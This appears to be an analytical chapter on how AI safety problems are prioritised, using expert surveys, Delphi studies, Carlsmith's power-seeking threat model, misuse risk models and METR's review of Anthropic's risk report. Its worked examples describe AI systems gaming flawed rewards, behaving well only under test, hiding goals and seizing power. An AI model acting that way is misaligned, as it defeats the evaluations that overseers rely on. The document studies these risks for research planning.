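Expert ratings may be circular, but few other sources compare dozens of AI problems at once. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025), conducted for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked 53 researchers to rate areas of technical research. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) asked 272 experts how much harm each of 24 AI risks would do over five years. These experts ranked the concentration of power fourth, but the IAPS ranking omits research on preventing it because too few people rated that area. Mismatches like this result from choices about whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine their answers.

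### Who answers

AI safety experts have no formal license, so anyone surveying them has to decide who counts as one. O'Brien and colleagues started with researchers whose papers they had cited as examples of each research area, then added people through further reading and recommendations. This method finds people who know the subject, but if an area has no papers, there are no authors to invite. Saeri and colleagues accepted people with two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. They recruited through a database, referrals, professional networks and a public form for volunteers. They acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues.

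Most people invited to these surveys don't take part. About one in ten of the 515 researchers invited by O'Brien and colleagues did. Of the 826 people whose invitations Saeri and colleagues could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. More than a decade ago, Bostrom and Müller told the 100 most-cited AI researchers that a questionnaire would reflect researchers' views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion" (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2025).

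A survey can overstate concern about a problem if researchers who think it is urgent are more likely to reply. Suppose 300 of 1,000 invited researchers think a problem is urgent. If 20% of those 300 reply and only 6% of the other 700 do, the survey will get 60 replies from the first group and 42 from the second. About 59% of respondents will then call the problem urgent, compared with 30% of everyone invited. This bias matters less for comparisons between problems if it raises every rating equally, but it matters a lot when whole specialisms don't reply.

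Who is surveyed matters even when the question is identical. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares polls that used the same statement, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. Some of the gap may come from timing, but the two polls would give readers quite different ideas of what "people" think.

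### What they rate

Saeri and colleagues asked experts to judge harms, which is close to judging importance as defined here. O'Brien and colleagues asked about research areas instead. They measured an area's importance by experts' agreement that solving its main problems, and putting the solutions to use, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in losses.

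These questions can have opposite answers. If a harm is enormous but technical research can do little about it, the harm should get a high rating and the research a low one. Agreement with the statement also doesn't show how much harm a respondent thinks the research would prevent. Someone who thinks research in an area would prevent one accident that kills 200 people and someone who thinks it would prevent the end of civilization can both strongly agree.

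Asking about harms also makes it hard to compare alignment problems, because only one of the 24 risks covers AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. A high rating for that risk shows that misalignment is serious compared with, for example, fraud, but it can't show whether deception during tests is a bigger problem than flawed reward signals. Someone would have to map the harms to particular research problems, and many alignment methods, such as interpretability, would match several harms.

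Both teams let respondents rate only the areas they knew. This keeps out uninformed guesses, but it also means that each area's average comes from a different group of people, including specialists rating their own field.

### The IAPS survey of research areas

O'Brien and colleagues divided technical research into 105 areas in 20 categories, starting from a 2024 review of safety problems in language models and revising the list with about 15 experts. They deliberately left out governance and social research. From December 2024 to March 2025, 53 people rated at least one area. Respondents chose the categories they knew and scored each area in them from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability. The tractability score measured how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The survey produced 546 assessments, or about five per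 area.

O'Brien and colleagues multiply the two averages to get a score they call promise, which has a maximum of 25. These are some of the 76 areas they ranked.

| Rank | Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
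| 3 | Tests for deception, persuasion and similar abilities | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 44 | Access control for model weights | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |

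Anyone judging neglect should use the importance scores and ignore the ranks. Access control got the same importance score as tests for deception but ranked 41 places lower, because respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much.

The top-ranked area has a perfect importance score from three people. A fourth person rated its tractability but not its importance. If that person had given it a 3 for importance, its average importance score would have dropped to 4.5 and its promise score to 19.1, and the area would have tied for fourth place.

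Small groups are more likely to produce extreme averages by chance, and this seems to have happened in the full results. Only 8 of the 76 areas had as few as three importance ratings, yet those areas account for the two highest averages (both 5.00) and the three lowest (2.00, 2.00 and 2.33). All five belong to two categories, so the same few people probably produced several of these averages. Some of the scores may still be about right. For example, it's plausible that a better theory of why large networks generalize would do little to prevent mass casualties.

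The survey is more informative where more people answered. Sixteen people rated research on hidden abilities, and with a variance of 0.38, the standard error of their average is about 0.15. The average from another sample of similar people would probably be within 0.3 of theirs. Twelve people rated verifiable AI architectures. A funder who saw only their average of 3.92 could take it for mild approval and would miss the disagreement among them. The variance was 2.63, which is possible on this scale only if at least one person strongly disagreed that the work was important.

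#### The 29 missing areas

O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either scale. These included every area in the categories of fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. The accountability category included methods for mitigating the concentration of power. O'Brien and colleagues also dropped tests of whether AI systems can automate AI research, although the researchers in the 25 interviews described earlier converged on that automation as a high-priority risk.

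These blanks are evidence about who answered the survey. Fairness has a large literature, and experts in it are not hard to find. Of the 272 experts in the later survey, 100 claimed expertise in unfair discrimination and 106 in privacy. The IAPS survey drew a different group. Among the 43 respondents who described their background, 84% named machine learning or computer science as their main field. In February 2025, O'Brien and colleagues wrote to 45 more people in categories with few answers, but four categories, plus research on systems other than language models, still had no results to report.

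Readers can easily mistake an area missing from the ranking for an unimportant one. Listing all 105 areas in the table, with "not enough ratings" beside the 29 that were left out, would have made the gap obvious. Another 29 areas were ranked on only three or four ratings of importance, so requiring at least five would have excluded more than half of the 105.

#### Whether respondents favoured their own work

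O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether respondents favoured their own fields, because responses were anonymous and did not record each person's specialism. Respondents had a motive and an opportunity to do so, since the opening page told them that the results would guide funders and then invited them to rate the areas in which they had expertise. Of the 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one area 4 or higher on both scales. O'Brien and colleagues read this as broad optimism about what research could achieve, but people promoting their own fields would have produced the same result.

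Some of the scores point the other way. People who had chosen the interpretability category gave feature and circuit analysis, a central part of that field, an importance score of only 3.43. Three people who chose the theory of deep learning gave two of its four areas a 2. These scores would fit a tendency for experts to be hard on the work they know best, as Boudreau and colleagues found with medical proposals. There were too few raters to say which tendency was stronger overall.

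### The Delphi study of harms

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times and sees other members' anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. They ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

The 24 risks came from the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into types. Every type got a usable number of ratings, from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk they knew, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, assuming companies and governments carried on as they were. Level 3, "substantial", covered 1 to 99 deaths, and level 4, "severe", covered up to a million. Level 5, "catastrophic", covered more than a million deaths, $100 billion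 in losses, or something comparable such as a global collapse of democracy.

| Risk | Raters | Mean severity (1–5) | Probability of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
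| False or misleading information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Misalignment ranked outside the top five, with a probability of catastrophe of about 17%. These figures are high partly because a $100 billion loss counts as a catastrophe even if no one dies, which is a lower bar than most discussions of AI catastrophe use.

The mean severities of these five risks differ by at most 0.05, which is too little to support a ranking. A panel could close that gap by moving 5 of its 100 percentage points up one level, for example from substantial to severe, and the intervals for catastrophe alone are 9 to 13 points wide. Each risk also had a different group of raters, so the difference could arise if the 71 people who rated false information were by temperament slightly less pessimistic than the 120 who rated dangerous capabilities.

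The probabilities of catastrophe support a slightly stronger conclusion. Dangerous capabilities are 8.7 points above false information, which is about two and a half times the standard error of the difference if the two groups of raters are treated as independent. That gap is probably not sampling noise, even though the intervals overlap. The 3.5-point gap between dangerous capabilities and power centralization is less than one standard error. Someone arguing that power centralization is neglected can therefore use the study to place it in a leading group of risks, but not to rank it below weapons or above false information.

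#### A different question, a different order

At the end, every expert saw all 24 risks and picked up to three that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth, but twentieth by severity.

Saeri and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may pick risks that are prominent in public debate when judging outside their own expertise, or they may care about harms that the severity scale captures badly. Emotional dependence on a chatbot, for example, is hard to express in deaths, dollars or damage to democracy. The raters and the question changed at the same time, so the results cannot separate these explanations. People could cite the eighth place to argue that overreliance is neglected, or the twentieth to argue that it isn't.

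The scale did not work for AI welfare, which concerns the possibility that AI systems have interests of their own. None of its ten areas of harm covers harm to an AI system. Experts were told to adapt the column for human and civil rights, and several said that their ratings reflected confusion about the question. Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their main figures and warn against reading the low scores as a judgement that the subject is unimportant. Readers who saw only a table of averages could not have distinguished these scores from valid ones.

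#### Disagreement without base rates

The experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophe is, especially for misalignment, dangerous capabilities, power centralization and AI welfare. These risks have no base rate, meaning no record of how often they have happened. People estimating harm from cybercrime can start from recorded losses and argue about the trend. On misalignment, some panel members started from evidence that models can already deceive, while others thought that AI systems have no goals of their own. No record of past events can show which starting point is better, so the estimates stay far apart.

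Survey estimates are least stable for the risks that alignment research exists to prevent. If a panel has two camps, and one puts the probability of catastrophe at 2% while the other puts it at 40%, the average depends mainly on how many people from each camp signed up. The average is 21% if the camps are the same size, but falls to 11.5% if there are three times as many sceptics, even though no individual's estimate has changed.

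### What repeated rounds can correct

A second round can remove disagreement that arises because people misread a definition or don't know a fact that another panel member can supply. Keeping the exchange written and anonymous also limits the influence of the most famous or outspoken members.

Later rounds use the same people, list and scale, so they can't correct a lopsided panel or an assumption that everyone shares, and discussion can't create a base rate. The confusion over AI welfare remained after all three rounds.

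Agreement can also grow for bad reasons. Members of this panel saw charts of everyone's earlier answers, and each new questionnaire came pre-filled with their own previous answers. They also saw AI-written summaries of the comments, along with the comments themselves, so a slanted summary would have reached everyone at once. Fifty-eight people left before the end. If they tended to hold unusual views, the rest would agree more closely without anyone having learned anything. A useful report of a Delphi study would show first-round and last-round answers side by side for the people who completed both.

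### How pooling changes the order

Averaging severity ratings treats the step from negligible to minor harm as equal to the step from severe to catastrophic. Suppose experts are certain that one risk will cause substantial harm, and think another has an even chance of causing negligible or catastrophic harm. Both have a mean severity of 3.0, but the first could kill at most 99 people, while the second has an expected toll of at least 500,000 deaths. The probability of catastrophe is usually a better guide to expected harm than mean severity, though it still counts two million deaths and human extinction as the same outcome.

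Spacing the top scores further apart avoids this but has a different weakness. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, had 14 workshop participants score 68 projects from 1 to 5. The projects were in AI security, a neighbouring field that includes controlling untrusted AI agents. Before averaging the scores, the researchers converted them to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to reflect how the scoring guide described each level.

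The published averages and standard deviations are detailed enough to work out the original scores for some projects. The top-ranked project was a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. Its nine raters gave it four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect a model while it runs, came fourth with four 5s and seven 4s.

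| Project | Original scores | Average of original scores | Average after conversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National deterrence strategy | 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 | 4.00 | 46.89 |
| Confidential computing | 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.36 | 42.73 |

The order of the two depends entirely on the conversion. The converted average is better if a 5 means ten times as much as a 4, but it makes the result depend on very few people. If one of the four people who gave the deterrence strategy a 5 had given it a 4, the strategy would have fallen from first place to seventh. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings. They also publish the figures needed for this calculation, which most rankings do not include.

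Their second ranking, of cost-effectiveness, divides a project's importance by the effort it needs and by the number of existing efforts plus one. The score therefore depends partly on how much attention a project already gets. A public collection of security guidance ranks first with an importance of only 8.75, so a high rank is weak evidence of how much harm is at stake.

Another option is to seek consensus without scoring problems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) began as a synthesis of existing research proposals. Its organizers circulated drafts to a steering committee and all the conference participants, and revised the text over several rounds until it set out points of broad consensus. This avoids false precision and allows a topic with only three specialists to be included if nobody objects. It also favours uncontroversial topics. Such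 a document can show that a wide range of researchers accept a problem as a priority, but it gives no ranking or measure of each problem's importance to compare with how attention is distributed.

### Insiders compared with other AI researchers

We would need insiders and outsiders to rate the same problems to check whether the gap between their ratings widens with the attention a problem gets. The best available comparison, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, covers beliefs instead. It reports safety researchers', academics' and industry workers' average agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

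| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The groups disagreed strongly about the size of the danger and about whether an off switch would work. They differed much less on self-preservation, one of the standard reasons for expecting the danger, and hardly at all on whether safety work wastes time. The gap between insiders and outsiders therefore varied with the argument for the field they were asked about.

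But the safety column seems to be based on only seven people's answers, since all nine of its averages are multiples of one seventh. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, with which the survey's author was also affiliated. A sample this small, drawn mostly from one programme, cannot represent safety researchers in general.

The Delphi study's data may allow a better test. Each panelist chose their top concerns from the full list of 24 risks and stated which risks they had expertise in. If the public data link those answers, an analyst could compare how often specialists in each risk picked it with how often the other panelists did, then check whether the difference was larger for the risks with the most research. The other panelists would still be AI risk experts, so the test would detect bias toward people's own specialisms but miss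 any bias common to the whole panel.

### Surveys against the four tests

The Delphi study comes closest to covering problems that nobody researches, because its list starts from harms and at least 34 people rated each entry. The list still depends on what earlier writers had thought of, and it leaves out harm to animals. The IAPS list starts from research, and respondents named 16 directions that were missing from it.

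Neither survey measures the problems in a unit that can be added up. The entries on the Delphi scale overlap. An AI system that helps somebody build a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and competitive dynamics is largely a cause of other risks on the list. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those were separate, independent events, the chance of at least one by 2030 would be at least 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading because they did not ask for the combined probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. Without a total, researchers cannot calculate each risk's share of the harm, so they cannot use the ratio of research share to burden share that medical researchers use.

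All these surveys fail the requirement that the people measuring have no stake in the result. Raters judged their own subjects, and Saeri and colleagues note that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialize in. The stake can also be financial. Three of the researchers behind *AI Security Priorities* work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits to AI developers, and Irregular's staff helped design the method. The resulting priorities include specifications for security testing and protocols for audits. The paper discloses this in detail, and RAND, the research organization that co-produced it, had reviewers without such interests look for signs of influence. The scores came from the workshop, which makes crude manipulation unlikely but doesn't prevent bias if the participants came through the same professional networks.

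Of the two main surveys, only the Delphi study can be checked against outcomes. Its estimates have an end date, September 2030, and definite thresholds for deaths and financial losses. Someone can check then whether harms at each level occurred, though people will disagree about which risk caused them. Until then, there is reason to suspect the estimates are too high, because superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions) tend to give much lower probabilities to extreme outcomes than specialists do. The IAPS ratings have no end date and concern what would happen if researchers solved a problem and everyone applied the solution, so no event could show that the three people who gave the top-ranked area a 5 should have given it a 3.

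## Using probabilities from threat models

The experts in the Delphi study put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment by 2030 at about 17%, but that kind of figure doesn't show the reasoning behind it. A threat model can show how an analyst reached an estimate. The analyst splits the path to harm into steps, estimates the probability of each, multiplies the probabilities and weights the result by the severity of the harm. Readers who disagree can then say which step they dispute.

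The method comes from engineering. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that estimated the risk of serious reactor accidents by breaking them down into smaller failures. The method works well if engineers can list the ways a part can fail, but listing them is much harder for an AI system that people use for almost anything.

### From a chain of events to a number

Each probability has to be conditional, which means it assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. For a path with three steps:

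P(harm) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2)

Multiplying P(harm) by the number of deaths the harm would cause gives the expected deaths, which can serve as a measure of importance.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst compares two failure modes over the same ten years. In one, a system trained on a flawed reward signal learns to produce work that looks right to its graders but isn't. In the other, a system behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested.

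| Step | Flawed reward | Good behaviour only in tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A leading system has the fault | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Somebody puts that system in charge of critical work | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Nobody catches the fault before it causes a disaster | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Probability of disaster | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The two are tied, and doubling any one of the six numbers breaks the tie. If people missed the flawed reward 20% of the time instead of 10%, its probability of disaster would be 0.04 and it would rank first. Evidence to settle whether the right figure is 10% or 20% would be hard to find.

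If each number could be too high or too low by a factor of two, three errors in the same direction would put the product off by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Either failure mode could then have a probability anywhere from 0.0025 to 0.16, and the ratio between them could be off by a factor of 64. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and a typical error of a factor of two in each step would give a typical error of a factor of about 3.3 (2 to the power √3) in the product. But someone who is too pessimistic about one step is probably too pessimistic about the others, so the errors would cancel less.

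Accounting for severity can make the ranking more reliable. If the flawed reward would kill 1,000 people and the test-detecting system 100,000, the expected deaths are 20 and 2,000. This hundredfold difference exceeds the factor of 64 that errors in the probabilities could produce at worst, so the ranking holds if the death tolls are about right. Threat models are therefore more useful for separating problems that differ by orders of magnitude than for ranking close ones.

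Expected deaths also provide the common unit that the surveys lacked. An analyst can add them up and calculate each problem's share, as long as no disaster is counted under more than one path.

### Carlsmith's estimate for power-seeking AI

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses six steps to estimate the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070.

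| Step by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
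| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Besides the final figure of about 5%, the running product implies a 13.5% chance of at least $1 trillion of damage and a 5.4% chance of human disempowerment. The difference is an 8.1% chance of enormous damage without disempowerment. An analyst measuring expected harm would have to count both this outcome and disempowerment.

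In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10% but did not give new figures for the six steps, so readers cannot tell which of them changed. Small changes to several steps would be enough, since raising each of the first five by about 15% of its value (for example, 65% to 75%, 80% to 92%, and 40% to 46%) doubles the total. Raising the first step to 100% and keeping the other five at their 2021 values gives only 7.9%.

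Carlsmith warned against taking the numbers too seriously. Low and high estimates for the steps gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% "depending on my mood".

The estimate covers a whole class of failures, so it can't show which alignment problems are neglected. Carlsmith discusses several reasons a dangerous system might be deployed. For instance, it could pretend to be better aligned than it is, or a company under competitive pressure could deploy it despite knowing the risk. To compare their importance, an analyst would have to split the third and fourth steps by cause and give each cause its own probabilities.

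Comparing the two routes would be easier than estimating the total risk. They share the first two steps and the last one, so a mistake in the probability of a shared step raises or lowers both estimates by the same proportion and cannot change which is higher. For example, two analysts who disagree about whether the systems will exist by 2070 can still agree about which route is worse.

### Paths that nobody has modelled

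A path left out of the model adds nothing to the total, even though nobody has judged its probability to be zero. Carlsmith suggested adding a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit the six steps, but called this "especially unprincipled". His estimate also leaves out kinds of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe without power-seeking.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about newer models in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop with 22 experts. They suggest that many of these models in effect give lower bounds on the risk, and report that there are no objective criteria for deciding when a set of scenarios is complete enough.

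One remedy is to reserve a share for unlisted failures. Suppose two problems account for 60% and 40% of the modelled harm. If the analyst reserves a quarter of all harm for unlisted failures, the two problems' shares fall to 45% and 30%. This corrects overconfidence about how much of the total harm each problem causes. But the size of the reserve is a guess, the ranking of the listed problems doesn't change, and the reserve doesn't identify which unlisted problems are neglected.

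A more systematic search can add some unlisted failures to the list. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework in which assessors work through categories of what an AI system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of society it could affect. Assessors trace paths backwards from possible harms as well as forwards from the system, and they consider harm from the system's incompetence as well as from its skill. They could find a path that no paper describes, but only if one of them can imagine it.

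Missing paths also make the measure depend on how much attention each problem already gets. If 300 people study one problem, they may describe twenty paths to disaster, while the only person studying another describes one. Adding up the probabilities will then favour the more studied problem, even if every number is right.

### Linked steps and extra steps

Multiplication gives the right answer only if the probabilities are conditional. Suppose a developer has two tests for deception, and each misses 10% of deceptive systems. If the misses are unrelated, 1% of deceptive systems will pass both tests. But if 5% of deceptive systems can recognise any test and always pass, and each test still misses 10% overall, about 5.3% will pass both, more than five times as many.

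Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume their inputs are independent, even though an AI system that is good at writing malicious software will probably also be good at helping it escape detection. Modelling such links takes a lot of work, because five inputs form 10 possible pairs and ten inputs form 45. Carlsmith avoided assuming independence by making each step's probability conditional on the earlier steps, but acknowledged that it is hard to fully imagine a world in which those steps had happened.

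Splitting a claim into more steps can make the product of the probabilities artificially low. If an analyst divides a near-certain claim into five parts that are each 99% likely, the product should be about 95%. People are often reluctant to assign 99%, and if they assign 90% to each part instead, the product is only 59%. Carlsmith checked for this by restating the argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is 4.6%, close to the original 5.1%. The check is fairly weak because, as Carlsmith admits, he was already used to the six-step version. Using very few steps is also risky, because one broad claim can hide several things that all have to go wrong.

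Uneven detail can bias comparisons between problems. A heavily studied failure mode may have a threat model with ten steps and several paths to failure, while an obscure one has a three-step sketch. The extra steps lower the estimated probability of the studied failure mode and the extra paths raise it, but there is no general reason to expect the two biases to cancel. An analyst can reduce both by describing every problem at the same level of detail.

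### Where the numbers come from

Carlsmith chose the steps and supplied the probabilities while working on existential risk at Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith acknowledged discussing these questions mostly with friends and colleagues who were "*heavily* selected" for being worried about them. A threat model built this way can be as circular as a survey answer, though readers can replace the numbers they don't accept.

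The usual remedy is outside elicitation, in which a facilitator uses a structured procedure to get probabilities from people who did not build the model. The workshop considered three sources, including specialists in subjects such as cybersecurity and generalist forecasters. The specialists give the most valid answers, but few of them also understand AI well enough. Generalist forecasters may do about as well on some questions, but it is unclear whether they do on highly technical ones.

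The third source is a language model playing the part of an expert, which is cheap and easy to repeat. Jackson and colleagues cite studies in which the models' estimates were coherent and correlated well with human estimates, but accuracy is harder to establish because groups of human experts disagree with each other. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, since an AI system would be estimating the danger from systems like itself.

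One of the studies they cite found that language models' estimates were biased toward contexts well represented in their training data. If that holds for AI risks, a simulated expert would have the most information about the problems researchers have written most about. Its estimates would then also depend on how much attention each problem has received, which would make them less useful for judging neglect.

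Asking outside experts for probabilities also leaves the analyst's steps unchanged, so if the analyst has left out a path, the experts will never give it a probability. A stronger version would let the experts draw their own paths before they see the analyst's.

Whoever supplies the numbers should give ranges. A sensitivity analysis then changes one input at a time to see how much the result changes. In a simple product, raising any input by 10% raises the result by 10%, so the input with the widest range matters most. In the flawed-reward example, if the first probability ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, the result ranges from 0.016 to 0.024. If the third ranges from 0.02 to 0.3, the result ranges from 0.004 to 0.06. Better evidence about the third step would therefore be more useful. But the ranges are judgements too, and testing one input at a time misses correlated errors.

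### Quantitative models of AI misuse

The most developed recent models estimate harm from people who misuse AI. Jackson and colleagues describe a six-step method that Murray and colleagues published in 2025. Modellers first choose representative attack scenarios. For each one, they use historical data to calculate a baseline, multiplying how often people attempt the attack, how often they succeed and how much damage a success does. They then estimate uplift, the extra risk from AI, by asking experts to judge from an AI system's benchmark scores how the system would change each input.

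Suppose criminals attempt an attack 200 times a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $2 million of damage with each success. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 300 and the success rate to 8%, expected damage rises to $48 million, an uplift of $28 million. The real models use probability distributions instead of single numbers, and a computer samples from them thousands of times to produce a range for annual damage.

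Barrett and colleagues applied the method to AI-assisted cyberattacks, using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, to split each attack into steps. They estimated how AI affects the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes, the chance of success at each step and the damage. They found uplift across the types of attack they modelled. In some scenarios it came from AI making attackers more capable, and in others from AI letting them attack more often or allowing less skilled people to take part.

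Another approach, which Jackson developed with several colleagues, uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each variable has a probability for every combination of its direct causes. It can represent shared causes and defensive measures that a simple chain would leave out. However, somebody has to supply all of these probabilities. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs 8 of them, and one with ten needs 1,024. A standard network also can't represent feedback, such as attackers changing tactics after defenders respond.

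These models give limited help in comparing alignment problems because they cover people using AI to do harm, and an AI system could help an attacker while doing exactly what its user intends. Jackson and colleagues note that ATT&CK has no equivalent for loss of control over AI systems, so modellers would have to invent the steps as well as the numbers.

Models of AI risk are hard to validate even for misuse, because the catastrophes they describe have not happened. Insurers, by contrast, can compare a flood model with flood records. The workshop's participants suggested testing individual parts of a model. For example, modellers can compare their assumption about how much an AI system helps novice hackers with a task to the result of a randomized trial. They can also list the assumption behind each input and revisit it when a more capable system appears. These checks can expose a bad input,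 but they can't show that the model includes every path to catastrophe.

Modellers can also build several models with different structures and compare them. Two models may give different figures for annual damage but rank the problems in the same order, and a claim about neglect often needs only the ranking. A shared ranking is much weaker evidence if the same people built both models or the same experts supplied the numbers. Murray and Jackson, who built the two approaches, also co-wrote the workshop paper that compares them, although they are open about the weaknesses of both.

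### METR's check of Anthropic's risk report

AI developers also assess the risks of their own systems, though they have a commercial stake in the answer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight main claims and rates their likelihood in words. For example, it rates unknown severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere as "very unlikely", and rates safeguards as "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed.

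Readers could turn these words into quite different numbers. If one reader takes them to mean 1% and 75%, the remaining risk is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.25%. If another takes them to mean 5% and 55%, it is 0.05 × 0.45 = 2.25%, nine times as much. One of the eight claims is that the threat modelling is sufficient. Stating this separately lets critics challenge the list of paths as well as the reasoning about each one.

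METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed two sections of the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted the review but did neither. Without the underlying data, reviewers can check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence Anthropic presented, but not whether Anthropic left something out.

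METR had much more access for its November review of the other section, which concerns AI systems speeding up AI research. Such a speedup matters to many threat models because it leaves people less time to notice and correct failures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

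Anthropic's policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes it as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but was not part of this project.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of the August report said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Cotra reports that in the first week of November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may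 imminently meet" its threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

The outside check therefore changed how readers should understand one input but not the conclusion that risk was low. Readers can't fully repeat the check. METR reports in its companion *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration, which is among the things readers would most need to judge what happens next.

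METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material, so readers know where they are relying on METR's judgement. Brinsa reports that even with eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff, METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before but would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Anthropic has measurements relevant to that question, but nobody has comparable data for many steps in an alignment threat model, such as whether a system would hide its goals for years.

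### The part of the harm that research could remove

A threat model can also show how much research could reduce a risk. In the first example, both failure modes had a 0.02 probability of disaster. Suppose one research programme could halve the chance that people miss a flawed reward, while another could cut the chance that they miss a test-detecting system by only a tenth. The first would lower the probability of disaster by 0.01 and the second by 0.002. If the disasters are equally severe, the two problems are equally important, but funding the first programme would reduce expected harm five times as much.

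Carlsmith's report deliberately leaves out which interventions would lower the risk, so the 5% is not an estimate of what alignment research could achieve. Some of the steps depend on politics, competition and how fast AI improves. The reductions from different programmes also can't simply be added together. If two programmes each halve the probability of a different step, together they remove 75% of the risk, not 100%.

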